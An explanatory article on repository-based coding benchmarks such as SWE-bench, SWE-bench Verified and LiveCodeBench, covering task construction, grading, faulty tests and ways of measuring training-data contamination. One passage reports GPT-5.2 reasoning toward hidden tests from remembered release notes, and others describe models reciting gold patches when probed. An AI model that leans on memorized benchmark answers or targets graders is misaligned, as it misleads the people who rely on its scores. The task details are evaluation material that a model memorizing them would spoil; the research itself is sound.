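# Coding benchmarks built automatically from open-source repositories, and how they are kept fresh and uncontaminated

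## How a change in a code repository becomes a test question

A coding benchmark is a set of programming tasks with a fixed way of marking the answers, which researchers and AI companies use to compare language models. Early ones such as HumanEval (2021) consisted mostly of self-contained exercises solvable in a few lines of code. Since 2023, many benchmarks have instead drawn on the public history of open-source software, where programmers have described many bugs, fixed them and written tests for the fixes. A program can collect these fixes and turn each one into a question with an automatic check. It can also collect newer fixes later, which matters because language models learn from the same public code.

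A score on such a benchmark can be misleading for three reasons. The model may have seen the answer in training, it may find the answer while the test is running, or the test may be wrong, so that good answers fail or bad ones pass. These problems have different causes, and fixing one often doesn't fix the others.

Much of the work in this area builds on a procedure that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, set out in October 2023.

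### Commits, issues and pull requests

Programmers keep a project's files in a repository, along with a record of every change. The unit of that record is the commit. As GitHub's *Commits* explains, a commit saves changes to one or more files under a unique ID, so anyone can later restore the project exactly as it stood at that point. (GitHub is a website that hosts code repositories.)

An issue is a bug report or feature request. To address it, a programmer prepares commits and opens a pull request, which proposes adding them to the project. Other contributors then discuss the change, run automated checks on it, and merge it once they are satisfied, according to GitHub's *About pull requests*.

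Those checks include tests, small programs that run part of the project and compare the result with the expected one. A careful contributor who fixes a bug also adds a test to show that the bug is gone. Such a pull request contains everything needed for an exam question. The issue states the problem, the commit just before the fix supplies the code to work on, and the fix is a model answer. The new tests can mark anybody else's answer, because they check how the code behaves and, in principle, don't depend on how it was written.

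### The SWE-bench pipeline

Jimenez and colleagues started from a list of the most downloaded Python packages of August 2023, checked the licences, and built the benchmark from 12 repositories. They chose popular projects because these tend to be better maintained and have better tests. The 12 repositories, which include the web framework Django, the machine-learning library scikit-learn and the algebra system SymPy, yielded 93,139 pull requests.

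A pull request became a candidate if the project had merged it, it resolved an issue, and it changed at least one file with a word such as "test" in its path. The collecting program detected resolved issues from phrases like "fixes #24" in the title, description or commit messages. The file condition is only a rough sign that the contributor wrote a test for the bug, since any edit to a test file satisfies it. These conditions left 11,407 candidates.

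The program then split each candidate's changes into two patches, which are text files that list lines to add and remove. Changes to test files became the test patch, and all other changes became the gold patch, the human-written reference solution. The titles and bodies of the linked issues became the problem statement. It left out comments posted after work on the pull request had begun, since they could give the solution away.

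To run the tests, the makers needed an execution environment with the right Python version and packages, and old code often needs old packages. They set up these environments by hand, one for each release version of each project. A separate environment for every task would have been most reliable but taken too much labour, while a single one per project would have failed on older versions. Later pipelines, such as SWE-bench-Live, automate this setup.

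Each candidate then went through a trial:

1. Restore the repository to the commit before the fix and install it.
2. Apply the test patch, run the tests and record the results.
3. Apply the gold patch, run the same tests again and record the results.

A test that fails in step 2 and passes in step 3 is called a fail-to-pass test, and it checks whether a solution fixes the problem. A test that passes in both steps is called a pass-to-pass test, and it checks that the solution hasn't broken something that already worked. Jimenez and colleagues discarded every candidate that had no fail-to-pass test or would not install and run.

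They also discarded candidates whose first run produced import or attribute errors. Such errors often mean that the tests call a function that the gold patch introduces, under a name nobody could guess from the issue. *SWE-Factory* (2025), which describes a later pipeline for four programming languages, uses the term "error2pass" for cases where the tests cannot run before the fix. It likewise concludes from a case study that including these cases in a benchmark can make models look weaker than they are.

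In the end, 2,294 tasks remained, about one in five of the candidates and one in forty of the original pull requests. The share that remained varied by project. Django went from 16,914 pull requests to 2,880 candidates and then 850 tasks, while the small web framework Flask went from 2,434 pull requests to 107 candidates and then 11 tasks. Django and SymPy together supply more than half of the tasks in SWE-bench, so a model's score depends heavily on how well it handles those two projects.

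### One task from start to finish

The task django__django-11451 is named after its repository and pull request number. It concerns how Django websites log users in. A site can have several "backends" for checking who a user is, and credentials meant for one may reach another in a form it cannot use. Augustin (2019) pointed out in *ModelBackend.authenticate() shouldn't make a database query when username is None* that when the standard backend received no username, it searched the database for a user without a name, which cannot exist, and then ran the password hasher, a slow calculation. The hasher call normally makes the response take about as long for a non-existent user as for a real one, so that an outsider cannot tell them apart by timing, but it only wasted time when there was no username.

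The report already contained a cure:

```python
if username is None or password is None:
    return
```

Augustin filed it on Django's bug tracker on 8 June 2019, and a patch was ready the same day. The project committed the fix on 10 June. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces the gold patch, which adds exactly those two lines to one file.

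Django's test suite now has a test for this behaviour, and the Linux distribution Debian publishes a later copy in *test_auth_backends.py*. The test swaps in a password hasher that counts how often it runs. It then tries to log in with no credentials, with only a username and with only a password, and each time it requires zero database queries and zero hasher runs. On the old code, these attempts reach the database and the test fails. With the two new lines it passes, which makes it a fail-to-pass test. Another test in the same file shows what a pass-to-pass test is for. It requires the hasher to run exactly once whether or not the user exists, so it would catch a solution that avoided the wasted work by deleting the hasher call.

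| Part of the task | In django__django-11451 | Does the model see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Problem statement | Augustin's report | Yes |
| Repository | Django as it stood before the fix | Yes |
| Gold patch | Two added lines in `django/contrib/auth/backends.py` | No |
| Test patch | The changes to Django's tests from the same pull request | No |
| Lists of grading tests | Which tests must go from fail to pass, and which must keep passing | No |

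Jimenez and colleagues include both the title and body of the report in the problem statement. The body of this report contains the finished solution, so a model only has to find the right method and put the lines in the right place. The title alone would be less helpful because it mentions only a missing username. A programmer who handled only that case would fail the test, because a login attempt without a password would still reach the database.

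### Marking an answer

The model replies with its own patch. The grading program restores the old code, applies the test patch and then the model's patch, and runs the tests. The task counts as resolved only if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes. A missing result counts as a failure, and so does a patch that still will not apply after an automatic attempt to tidy its format. The benchmark score is the resolved rate, the share of tasks resolved.

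Projects in SWE-bench average 438,000 lines of code, more than models could read at once in 2023, so Jimenez and colleagues used a search program to pick out files that looked relevant. The best model in that setting, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. Models now usually work inside a scaffold, a program that lets them search the repository, edit files and run commands, but the marking rule has not changed.

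### What an automatic check verifies

A "verified" task in an automatic pipeline is one whose grading tests fail on the old code and pass once the gold patch is applied. This checks the tests against only two of the many possible programs. A fair question needs tests that pass for every correct solution and fail for every incorrect one, and no pipeline can establish that by running one solution.

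The gold patch is also more likely to pass the tests than other valid solutions, because it comes from the same pull request and shares the contributors' arbitrary choices. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn. The issue points out that a function ignores a setting called `copy` and asks whether the reporter has missed something. The test requires the function to warn that the setting is unused, in the exact words the contributors chose while discussing the pull request. The gold patch passes, but a model that sensibly made the setting work would fail, as would one that gave the right warning in different words.

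Such cases are common. Software developers who reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench tasks for OpenAI flagged 61.1% of them for tests that might reject valid solutions. That figure is probably too high, because a task was flagged if even one of its three reviewers objected, but half that rate would still be a serious problem. The filter against invented names also missed at least one case. In a task from the code checker Pylint, OpenAI found tests that import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue.

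A patch can also pass the tests without solving the problem. The median SWE-bench task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, so the evidence that a patch solves the problem may rest on a single test. Jimenez and colleagues, who created SWE-bench, warned that passing tests does not guarantee that generated code is reliable, and that such code was often less thorough or less readable than human work.

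The "Verified" in SWE-bench Verified, a 2024 selection of 500 tasks, means that human reviewers read each task's issue and tests and found no serious fault.

### Contamination and its routes

Contamination is overlap between a model's training data and a benchmark's tasks or solutions. A task made from public code, or its solution, can enter training data in several ways, and most of them apply to the Django example. Its two-line fix appears in the bug report, a public mailing-list archive of that report, the commit, and the later versions of Django that kept it. The grading tests are hidden from the model only during evaluation, and anyone collecting training data can download them from Debian.

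Release notes are a less obvious source of contamination. The notes for Django 4.1 mention a new parameter called `edit_only`, and the tests for another SWE-bench task require a parameter with that name, although the issue doesn't ask for it. A model that has read the notes can supply the name without having seen the patch. Copies of the benchmark are a greater risk because each record contains the issue, the gold patch and the tests. OpenAI advises benchmark makers to password-protect such files and developers to filter out documents that contain "canary strings", unique marker texts inserted for this purpose.

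Training on other changes to the same repository can also help a model. A model trained on hundreds of Django fixes has learned the project's conventions and may have seen later versions of the files it now has to repair. To avoid this, Jimenez and colleagues trained their own model, SWE-Llama, on 19,000 pairs of issues and pull requests from 37 repositories, none of which were among the 12 in the test.

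Some developers train on pull requests deliberately, because these show how programmers work. The training data in *daVinci-Dev* (2026) includes pull requests with their issues and commits, and its makers took steps to remove samples related to SWE-bench Verified. For HumanEval they used a common kind of filter. It lists every run of 13 tokens (words or pieces of words) in a benchmark item *e* and in a training document *x*, and calculates

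leakage ratio = |G<sub>e</sub> ∩ G<sub>x</sub>| / |G<sub>e</sub>|,

where G<sub>e</sub> and G<sub>x</sub> are the two sets of runs. A ratio of 1 means that the document contains every run in the item. The method finds copies well, but an explanation of the same fix in different words would score close to zero.

A contaminated model may not reproduce a solution word for word. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark whose refactoring tasks also come from merged pull requests, compares models' patches with the gold patches. It reports much less similarity than copying would produce, but acknowledges that this does not prove the absence of contamination. The evidence of memorization is much stronger for SWE-bench. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) reports clear signs of it on more than 65% of SWE-bench Verified tasks for every model tested.

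### Freshness

The obvious defence is to use tasks that did not exist when the model was trained. A model's training cutoff is the date its developer gives for the end of its training data. A task is fresh for a model if it is more recent than that cutoff, and stale otherwise. Freshness therefore depends on the model as well as the task. Django's June 2019 fix would be a fresh task for a model whose data ended in 2018, but it is stale for any model with data from 2020.

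The choice of date matters too. SWE-bench records when the contributor opened the pull request, but the issue may have been public long before that, perhaps with a proposed solution in it, as in Augustin's report. *SWE-PRBench* (2026), a benchmark for code review, recommends that evaluators use only pull requests merged after the cutoff of each model they test. This keeps the merged version out of the training data if the developer has stated the cutoff correctly, but the data may still include an early draft or an old discussion.

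Jimenez and colleagues presented SWE-bench as a benchmark they could keep extending, so that new models would always face issues from after their training. They also checked whether the age of a task affected their own results, by comparing tasks from before 2023 with later ones. When given the files that needed editing, Claude 2 resolved 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer ones. GPT-4, which they ran on a quarter of the benchmark, fell from 1.96% to zero, but most models showed little difference, and they took this as a sign that models were not relying on memory. The evidence is weak because the models failed at nearly every task, so a few more or fewer successes could change the comparison, and because a single dividing date doesn't account for the models' different training cutoffs.

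A task that is fresh for every model today may not be fresh for next year's models, whose training data can include the repository, the discussion and the benchmark. Anyone who relies on freshness has to keep finding new tasks and check which ones are still fresh for each model.

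## LiveCodeBench: scoring models only on problems newer than their training data

LiveCodeBench takes its questions from programming contests rather than repositories. Each question asks for one short program that turns a given input into the right output, so there is no project to install or existing code to repair. To guard against contamination, LiveCodeBench dates every question and scores each model only on questions newer than the model's training data. Later repository benchmarks, such as SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench, adopted this method.

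### Collecting and dating the problems

The websites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces hold regular timed contests in which thousands of people solve new problems. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes programs that copy these problems, along with tests and correct solutions where available. The contest date serves as the problem's release date. This date is more reliable than those of most repository tasks, because contestants normally see a problem for the first time when the contest starts.

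The collection program drops problems with images and those it cannot grade by comparing outputs, such as problems with several correct answers. Jain and colleagues also left out the harder contests, because the models of the time would have failed nearly every problem in them, making it hard to distinguish the models by score. Of the 511 problems in the May 2024 release, 267 came from AtCoder's beginner contests, 235 from LeetCode, and nine from Codeforces, whose problems proved harder.

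AtCoder makes its hidden tests available, so LiveCodeBench uses them directly. LeetCode doesn't, so Jain and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write programs that generate inputs for its problems, some random and some designed to catch typical mistakes, and then checked the inputs against known correct solutions. Each problem has 17 tests on average. More tests would slow down grading, and scores hardly changed beyond about 20 tests per problem.

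Some faulty problems remain in the benchmark. According to systems-analysis.ru's *LiveCodeBench*, the maintainers publish a list of problems with wrong tests or more than one valid answer. The default version is now a "lite" one with many of the tests removed, so it runs faster, but a wrong program is slightly more likely to pass.

### Scoring over a window of dates

A model writes ten programs for each problem. Its score, called pass@1, is the average share of programs that pass every test:

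pass@1 = (1/n) × Σ (c<sub>i</sub>/10),

where n is the number of problems released between two chosen dates and c<sub>i</sub> is the number of correct programs for problem i. LiveCodeBench's software accepts a start date and an end date, and it can work out the score for any window from one saved run.

To test a single model, an evaluator sets the start date just after the model's training cutoff. If the developer has not published a cutoff, Jain and colleagues use the model's release date. This is cautious because the model must have been trained before its release, but it excludes some problems the model had never seen.

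A fair comparison of several models needs a window that starts after the latest of their cutoffs. Jain and colleagues' main comparison starts too early, in September 2023. They chose that date to exclude problems that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek may have trained on, which left 349 of the 511 problems. But they list a cutoff of late October 2023 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and late January 2024 for Codestral, a coding model from the French company Mistral. Some problems in the window were therefore published before those two models' cutoffs. Starting in February 2024 would have solved this but left only about 150 problems.

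### The falls in the 2024 results

Dated problems also make it possible to look for contamination, by plotting a model's score against the month in which the problems appeared. Jain and colleagues found that several models did much worse on LeetCode problems from after their cutoffs. The extended version that Jain, Han and colleagues (2025) presented at a conference gives these results:

| Model | Approximate cutoff | Change in score |
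|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B, base version | August 2023 | LeetCode: from about 60% on May 2023 problems to about 0% on September 2023 problems |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B, instruction-tuned version | August 2023 | Sharp fall on LeetCode problems after August 2023 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | Sharp fall on LeetCode problems after October 2023 |
| Codestral | January 2024 | From 36.5% on problems up to January 2024 to 28.3% on later ones |
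| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2023 | No significant change |
| Mistral Large | January 2023 | No significant change |

The fall in the DeepSeek base model's score is much too large to be luck, even though a month contains only about 20 LeetCode problems. Its developers had noticed higher scores on the LeetCode contests of July and August 2023, and acknowledged that contamination was possible. Codestral's fall is weaker evidence of contamination. The benchmark gained roughly 40 problems a month, so the difference between Codestral's two scores has a standard error of about four points, and a fall of eight could conceivably be due to chance.

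The extended version also reports a fall after April 2024 for a model it labels "Claude-3S". It uses the same label for a model with no significant change, so this case adds little evidence.

Scores on AtCoder problems stayed fairly level for every model. This suggests that contest problems in general did not become harder in late 2023, although LeetCode's might have. GPT-4 Turbo's steady scores make that less likely. Its training data ended just before the benchmark's first problems appeared, so all of them were new to it, and a large jump in difficulty should have lowered its scores too. Mistral Large is less useful as a check because its listed cutoff of 1 January 2023 is doubtful. The list gives the same date for more than twenty models from different developers.

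### Separating contamination from difficulty

The comparison with GPT-4 Turbo can be turned into a calculation. Suppose that a model's score on the problems of some period is

S = a − d + k,

where a is the model's ability, d is the number of points that the difficulty of that period takes off, and k is the number of points that contamination adds. The tested model, T, has a cutoff between an old period and a new one, so contamination can raise only its old score. Its fall from the old period to the new is

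F<sub>T</sub> = S<sub>T</sub>(old) − S<sub>T</sub>(new) = [d(new) − d(old)] + k<sub>T</sub>.

Ability cancels out, but the change in difficulty remains mixed with the contamination. To remove it, take a control model, C, whose cutoff is later than both periods. It may have seen the old and the new problems alike. If that helped it equally in both periods, its contamination cancels out as well, and its fall is just the change in difficulty:

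F<sub>C</sub> = d(new) − d(old).

Subtracting gives the contamination of the tested model:

k<sub>T</sub> = F<sub>T</sub> − F<sub>C</sub>.

Economists call this method difference in differences. It also works with a control whose cutoff is earlier than both periods, such as GPT-4 Turbo, and then it requires no assumption about how much contamination helped the control. Jain and colleagues did not do the subtraction, but with a control whose scores barely moved, most of DeepSeek's fall would remain.

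Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Invented model | Cutoff | Problems from July–December 2023 | Problems from January–June 2024 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model | 31 December 2023 | 60% | 42% | 18 points |
| Control model | 31 December 2024 | 70% | 63% | 7 points |

Judging by the control, harder problems account for 7 of the 18 points, leaving 11 for contamination. Without contamination, the tested model would have scored about 49% on the older problems. A plain before-and-after comparison would attribute all 18 points to contamination.

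This estimate assumes, among other things, that harder problems lower both models' scores by the same number of points, which is rarely quite true of models with different abilities. In Jain and colleagues' results, an early version of GPT-4 Turbo solved 84.4% of easy problems and 24.0% of medium ones, while the instruction-tuned DeepSeek model solved 55.6% and 9.0%. If a tenth of the problems changed from easy to medium, GPT-4 Turbo would lose about 6.0 points and DeepSeek about 4.7. That error is small, but it grows with the size of the change and becomes serious if one model is already close to 0% or 100%. Choosing a control model of similar ability reduces the error, as does comparing easy problems only with easy ones.

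The control must also have gained equally from contamination in both periods. Older problems have had more time to spread through blogs and training sets, so a control with a late cutoff may have gained more from them. If the control in the example gained 5 points from contamination on the old problems and 2 on the new, then difficulty accounts for only 4 points of its 7-point fall, and the tested model gained 14 points from contamination, not 11.

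The method also depends on the stated cutoffs being right. As systems-analysis.ru points out, a published cutoff may describe only one stage of training, and a developer may use newer data in a later stage. If a model's training included some of the "new" problems, its score will fall less after the cutoff, and the method will underestimate its contamination.

Finally, each period needs enough problems. With 200 in each, the 11-point difference in the example would have a standard error of up to about 7 points. The actual error would be somewhat smaller, because both models answer the same problems and some of the chance variation in their scores cancels out.

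Even a good estimate may hold for only one programming language. In *Multi-LCB*, Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues (2026) adapted LiveCodeBench's Python problems to eleven other languages and found that the signs of contamination differed between languages.

### A live benchmark that stopped moving

LiveCodeBench grew from 400 problems in its first release to 1,055 in its sixth, according to NVIDIA's *livecodebench* documentation. The sixth release, v6, covers May 2023 to April 2025. It was still the latest release in the official repository on 10 July 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru, so the newest problems were more than a year old by then.

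LiveCodeBench has no fresh problems for a model with training data from after April 2025. An evaluator can still run the benchmark, but has no later period to compare with, so the dates can no longer help show whether a high score reflects real skill, memory or both. For such models, LiveCodeBench has become a fixed benchmark. The dates are still of some use in research on older models, and any newer model can now serve as a control with a late cutoff.

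The benchmark has also become too easy. In Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026), a table of results from an independent testing company, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was first on 1 September 2026 with 90.52%, and the model in fiftieth place was only about seven points behind. The order within that range means little. For example, OpenAI's small GPT-5 Mini scored 86.61%, while its GPT-5.5, which costs twenty times as much per unit of input, scored 85.30%. Vals AI has archived the benchmark and does not run it on new models.

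New problems would make the benchmark fresh again, but not necessarily hard enough for today's models. Jain and colleagues limited the problems' difficulty to suit the models of 2024, so they would have to raise that limit as well as resume collecting.

Published scores are also hard to compare because evaluators use problems from different date ranges. NVIDIA's software offers one range from July 2024 to January 2025 and another from August 2024 to February 2025. In its *NousCoder-14B* announcement, Nous Research reports a score on "LiveCodeBench v6" that covers only August 2024 to May 2025.

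Ivanova and colleagues measured a score of 71.1% in Python for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on problems from February to May 2025. Vals AI reports 83.23% for the same model on a dataset it describes as v6, with problems from May 2023 onwards. The second score may be higher because the older problems are easier or were in the training data, or because the two tests differed in how long they let the model reason.

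### LiveCodeBench Pro

In *LiveCodeBench Pro*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) criticised the original benchmark for easy problems and weak tests. They also noted that selecting problems by date does not stop a model with web access from looking up a solution during the test. Their successor benchmark began with 584 problems from before 25 April 2025, taken from Codeforces and from the contest series that lead to the world championships for university students (ICPC) and school students (IOI). It leaves out LeetCode.

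For LiveCodeBench Pro, Zheng and colleagues save each problem while the contest is still running, before any solutions are online, and mark answers with the organisers' own tests. On Codeforces, those tests improve after the contest starts, because contestants can submit inputs that break other people's programs, and the site adds the successful ones to its tests. Like LiveCodeBench, the benchmark stays fresh only as long as people keep adding new problems.

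It replaces the percentage score with an Elo rating, the kind of rating that chess players have. Codeforces gives each problem a rating d based on how contestants did, so that a person with rating d has an even chance of solving it. A model with rating r should solve the problem with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(d − r)/400</sup>),

and Zheng and colleagues look for the r that best fits the model's successes and failures. (They also include a prior assumption about likely ratings, which keeps the estimate stable when there are few results.)

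At launch, OpenAI's o4-mini-high had the highest rating, 2116. It solved 53.5% of the medium problems, and no model solved any of the hard ones, which are rated above 3000. In 2026, Codesota's *LiveCodeBench Pro* leaderboard lists Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2887. By the rating formula, an increase from 2116 to 2887 raises a model's chance of solving a problem rated 3000 from 0.6% to 34%.

The rating system corrects for difficulty by using human contestants as the control. If a contest is harder for everyone, its problems get higher ratings, so a model can solve fewer of them without losing rating points. Yet Zheng and colleagues found that the ratings of all three models they followed over time fell sharply in recent contests. o4-mini-high's rating fell from above 2300 to around 1900, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by nearly 600 points to about 1400, changes rarely seen in human ratings.

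The third model, o3-mini, also fell in rating, although its training cutoff is September 2023 and it should not have seen any of the recent contests. So the pattern that looks like contamination of the older contests when humans are the control may have another cause. Zheng and colleagues suggest that organisers had begun to choose problems that language models find especially hard, to stop contestants from using the models to cheat. This would have made the problems harder for models but not for people. Another language model is therefore a better control than a human contestant, because such a change is likely to affect it too.

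## SWE-bench Verified: what happened to a fixed set of tasks

SWE-bench Verified is a fixed set of 500 tasks, most with gold patches from before 2023. It has no tasks newer than current models' training data, so researchers can't expose contamination by comparing scores on tasks from before and after a model's training cutoff, as they did with LiveCodeBench. They have had to look for signs of memorization in other ways.

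### Choosing the 500 tasks

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified with the SWE-bench team in August 2024 because it suspected that faulty tasks were making models look weaker than they were. It recruited 93 developers experienced in Python, who first had to pass a trial based on 50 tasks that its engineers had labelled. Three developers then reviewed each of 1,699 tasks. They rated, from 0 to 3, how much the issue left unclear and how likely the fail-to-pass tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI took the worst of the three ratings on each measure and excluded any task that scored 2 or 3 on either.

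The review eliminated 68.3% of the tasks and left about 540. OpenAI kept as many as it could of the tasks that would take longest and chose the rest at random to reach 500. The reviewers still thought that only 45 of the 500 would take a developer more than an hour, and that 196 would take less than 15 minutes. GPT-4o resolved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the original. Part of the increase came from a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which is expected if the review removed tasks that no model could pass.

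The reviewers were looking for issues with too little detail, but other issues give away the solution. *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) examined 251 patches with which GPT-4 had passed tasks in the original SWE-bench. In 82 cases, the issue or its comments contained the solution. In another 78, the patch was wrong, incomplete or in the wrong place, and weak tests let it through. Counting only the other 91 cut GPT-4's score from 12.47% to 3.97%. In SWE-bench Verified, 37 of the 112 tasks that GPT-4 had passed also gave away the solution. These counts of leaked solutions may be somewhat high, because they include solutions in comments, which a model doesn't see in the standard set-up.

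At the launch of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI warned that models trained on public text had probably seen the tasks. The benchmark still became the standard one to report. According to *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic listed its scores beside their other headline results when they released models, and the scores were then used in sales material and in companies' decisions about which tools to buy. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting the scores, citing contamination and faulty tests.

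### Naming the faulty file without seeing the code

Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic the name of a repository and the text of an issue, but no code, and asked which file needed fixing. An answer was correct only if it exactly matched the path of a file in the gold patch. OpenAI's o3 was correct on 76% of SWE-bench Verified tasks.

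That could mean that o3 knows popular projects well, or that many issues mention the file. So Liang and colleagues ran the same test on other sets of tasks, and calculated the results without issues that contained a file path or an import statement. They also removed from the file the functions that the gold patch changes, and asked models to write them. They then measured what share of the five-token sequences in each model's answer also appeared in the real, corrected code. Claude Opus 4 had the highest share.

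| Set of tasks | o3 names the right file | Same, without issues that mention a path | Claude Opus 4: overlap with the corrected function |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (500) | 76% | 70% | 34.9% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks (200) | 69% | 63% | 28.7% |
| Newer issues from the same repositories (217) | 59% | 50% | 18.2% |
| Other popular Python projects, such as pandas and PyTorch (245) | 55% | 47% | 13.9% |
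| RefactorBench, handwritten restructuring tasks (39) | 43% | 42% | 18.1% |
| Tasks in the language C# (75) | 30% | 18% | 16.4% |

(The paper's abstract gives 53% as the most that any model achieved outside SWE-bench's repositories, but its chart goes up to 56%.)

Memorization doesn't explain all of these gaps. OpenAI's reviewers chose the Verified tasks for their clear issues, which make the file easier to guess, whereas RefactorBench describes each task in about 15 tokens. The second and third rows make a fairer comparison because they cover the same repositories and neither is limited to tasks that reviewers selected. All ten models scored 9 to 19 points lower on the newer issues.

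Liang and colleagues conclude that the models have memorized particular tasks and are also biased towards SWE-bench's 12 repositories. Their results support the claim about memorization better than the one about bias. The models did about as well on newer issues from those repositories as on issues from other popular projects, so the repositories gave them little advantage.

Part of the fall on newer issues may also come from changes in the projects. Files move, so a model that remembers Django as it was in 2020 will find a bug from 2020 more easily than one from 2025, even if it has never seen either fix. The rewritten functions are better evidence of whether a model has seen a fix. On SWE-bench Verified, those by Claude models were slightly closer to the corrected code than to the faulty code, while on the newer issues most models' functions were slightly closer to the faulty code.

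In a last test, the models saw only the lines before a changed passage, with no problem description. Claude Opus 4 wrote at least one passage identical to the gold patch in 31.6% of the Verified tasks, and o3-mini did so in 11.7%. Some of these matches may be lucky guesses, since a passage can be a single line, and Liang and colleagues report no other set of tasks for comparison.

### Drawing solutions out of the models

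To test whether models had memorized complete solutions, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every Verified task. GPT-5 had the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests. It had 15 turns, could change its approach after each reply, and could write the opening words of the other model's answer. Another model assessed how much new detail each reply revealed. For the strongest cases, a further check made sure that GPT-5 had not revealed too much, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

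Gemini 3 Flash required the least information. Given the ID of a Django task about usernames that end in a line break, it produced the gold patch, including the new pattern for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change.

GPT-5.2 received the ID of the Django login task described earlier and part of its title. It named the right file and method and wrote the two lines of the fix, including the check for a missing password, which isn't in the title. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, but the position of the lines is wrong. GPT-5.2 put them too early in the method, before Django has looked for the username under a site's own field name, so a login that supplied the username that way would fail.

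Claude Opus 4.5 received the ID of a task from the astronomy library Astropy and a short summary of the change. It quoted a comment from the code word for word, along with the lines below it. But the gold patch only deletes that passage, so Claude had recalled the code from before the fix, which every model receives during the test anyway. This makes it weaker evidence than the other two examples.

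In *Cross-Context Verification*, Song (2026) gave the same three tasks and six others to a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, five times each in separate sessions. For each of the two Django tasks, the five answers were identical, took under six seconds on average and closely matched the gold patch. For the Astropy task, the answers varied, differed from the gold patch and began with an analysis of the problem, which Song takes as a sign of real reasoning. Nine tasks are too few to generalize from, and identical answers are poor evidence of memorization in the login task because the issue contains the fix.

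OpenAI's probe shows that models from three developers had seen at least some of the tasks or their code, but it doesn't measure how much this raised their scores. OpenAI gives examples but doesn't say how many tasks each model could reproduce. The probe coaxed models for 15 turns, which an ordinary test doesn't do, and a model that could recite a solution might also have found it by reasoning. A model that fails to recite a solution may still have seen it.

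### A remembered parameter

In one case, GPT-5.2's memory of Django visibly helped it during an ordinary attempt at django__django-14725, the task whose tests require the unstated parameter `edit_only`. OpenAI published part of the model's written reasoning, which dated Django's addition of `edit_only` to about version 4.1 or 4.2 and identified the repository as a 2022 development version of 4.1, probably from before the addition. The model decided to add the parameter because hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

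A filter for copies of the benchmark would not have prevented this, because it would leave Django's release notes in the training data.

OpenAI began to suspect contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. Those tasks account for 6.2 points on the benchmark, about as much as the best score had gained over the previous six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%). OpenAI shows the model's reasoning for only one of them, so contamination may not explain the others.

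### How many points memory is worth

The argument that contamination matters little goes back to SWE-bench's original comparison of older and newer tasks. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) still cites that comparison, although it is weak evidence. Two studies from 2026 give better estimates of how much contamination matters.

Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, first test whether a model has trained on a repository. They pick lines that recur in the repository and end in a word that is rare elsewhere and hard to guess, and ask the model to complete them. If it would get each word right with probability P<sub>0</sub> without having seen the repository, the chance of at least k correct answers out of n is

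p = Σ<sub>i=k…n</sub> C(n, i) P<sub>0</sub><sup>i</sup> (1 − P<sub>0</sub>)<sup>n−i</sup>,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. With a P<sub>0</sub> of 0.08, roughly the best setting they found for Python, ten correct answers out of 50 would give a p of about 0.006, which is strong evidence that the model has seen the repository.

By this test, every closed model examined had seen all the repositories. A further check therefore separates contaminated tasks from clean ones. A task counts as contaminated if the code from the gold patch was still in the project at the model's training cutoff, and as clean if later changes had already removed it. For recent models, between 149 and 174 of the 500 tasks are clean.

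The ten best submissions on the benchmark's leaderboard scored 5.2% to 11.8% lower, in relative terms, on the clean tasks than on the full set. Wu and colleagues also report that this drop shrank from 42.5% for GPT-4 in 2023 to 5.2% for the best model of 2025, and conclude that newer models rely less on memory. The trend is less steep than it sounds, because a relative drop shrinks automatically as scores rise, and GPT-5, the newest model on their list, still lost 10.3%.

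The clean tasks are also harder. Tasks that would take a developer one to four hours make up 8% of the full set but 14% of the 174 clean tasks. The last column of this table corrects for that by giving each difficulty level the same weight in the clean set as in the full set.

| Model | Released | All 500 tasks | Clean tasks | Fall in points | Fall at equal difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 22.4% | 12.9% | 9.5 | 7.4 |
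| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 47.2% | 33.3% | 13.9 | 11.2 |
| Doubao-Seed | May 2025 | 78.8% | 74.7% | 4.1 | 1.2 |
| Claude 4 | May 2025 | 76.8% | 70.1% | 6.7 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 71.8% | 64.4% | 7.4 | 4.1 |

With so few clean tasks, chance can shift these figures by about three points. The drops for GPT-4 and GPT-4o are too large to be chance, but those for the 2025 models could be mostly chance. The method may also underestimate contamination, because a "clean" patch may have been in an older copy of the project and because discussions of the fix aren't covered.

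Having seen a fix doesn't guarantee success either. Wu and colleagues looked at 30 tasks that the ten best submissions all failed, even though the models had probably seen the fixes. In 16 of them, the models tried to repair the wrong part of the code.

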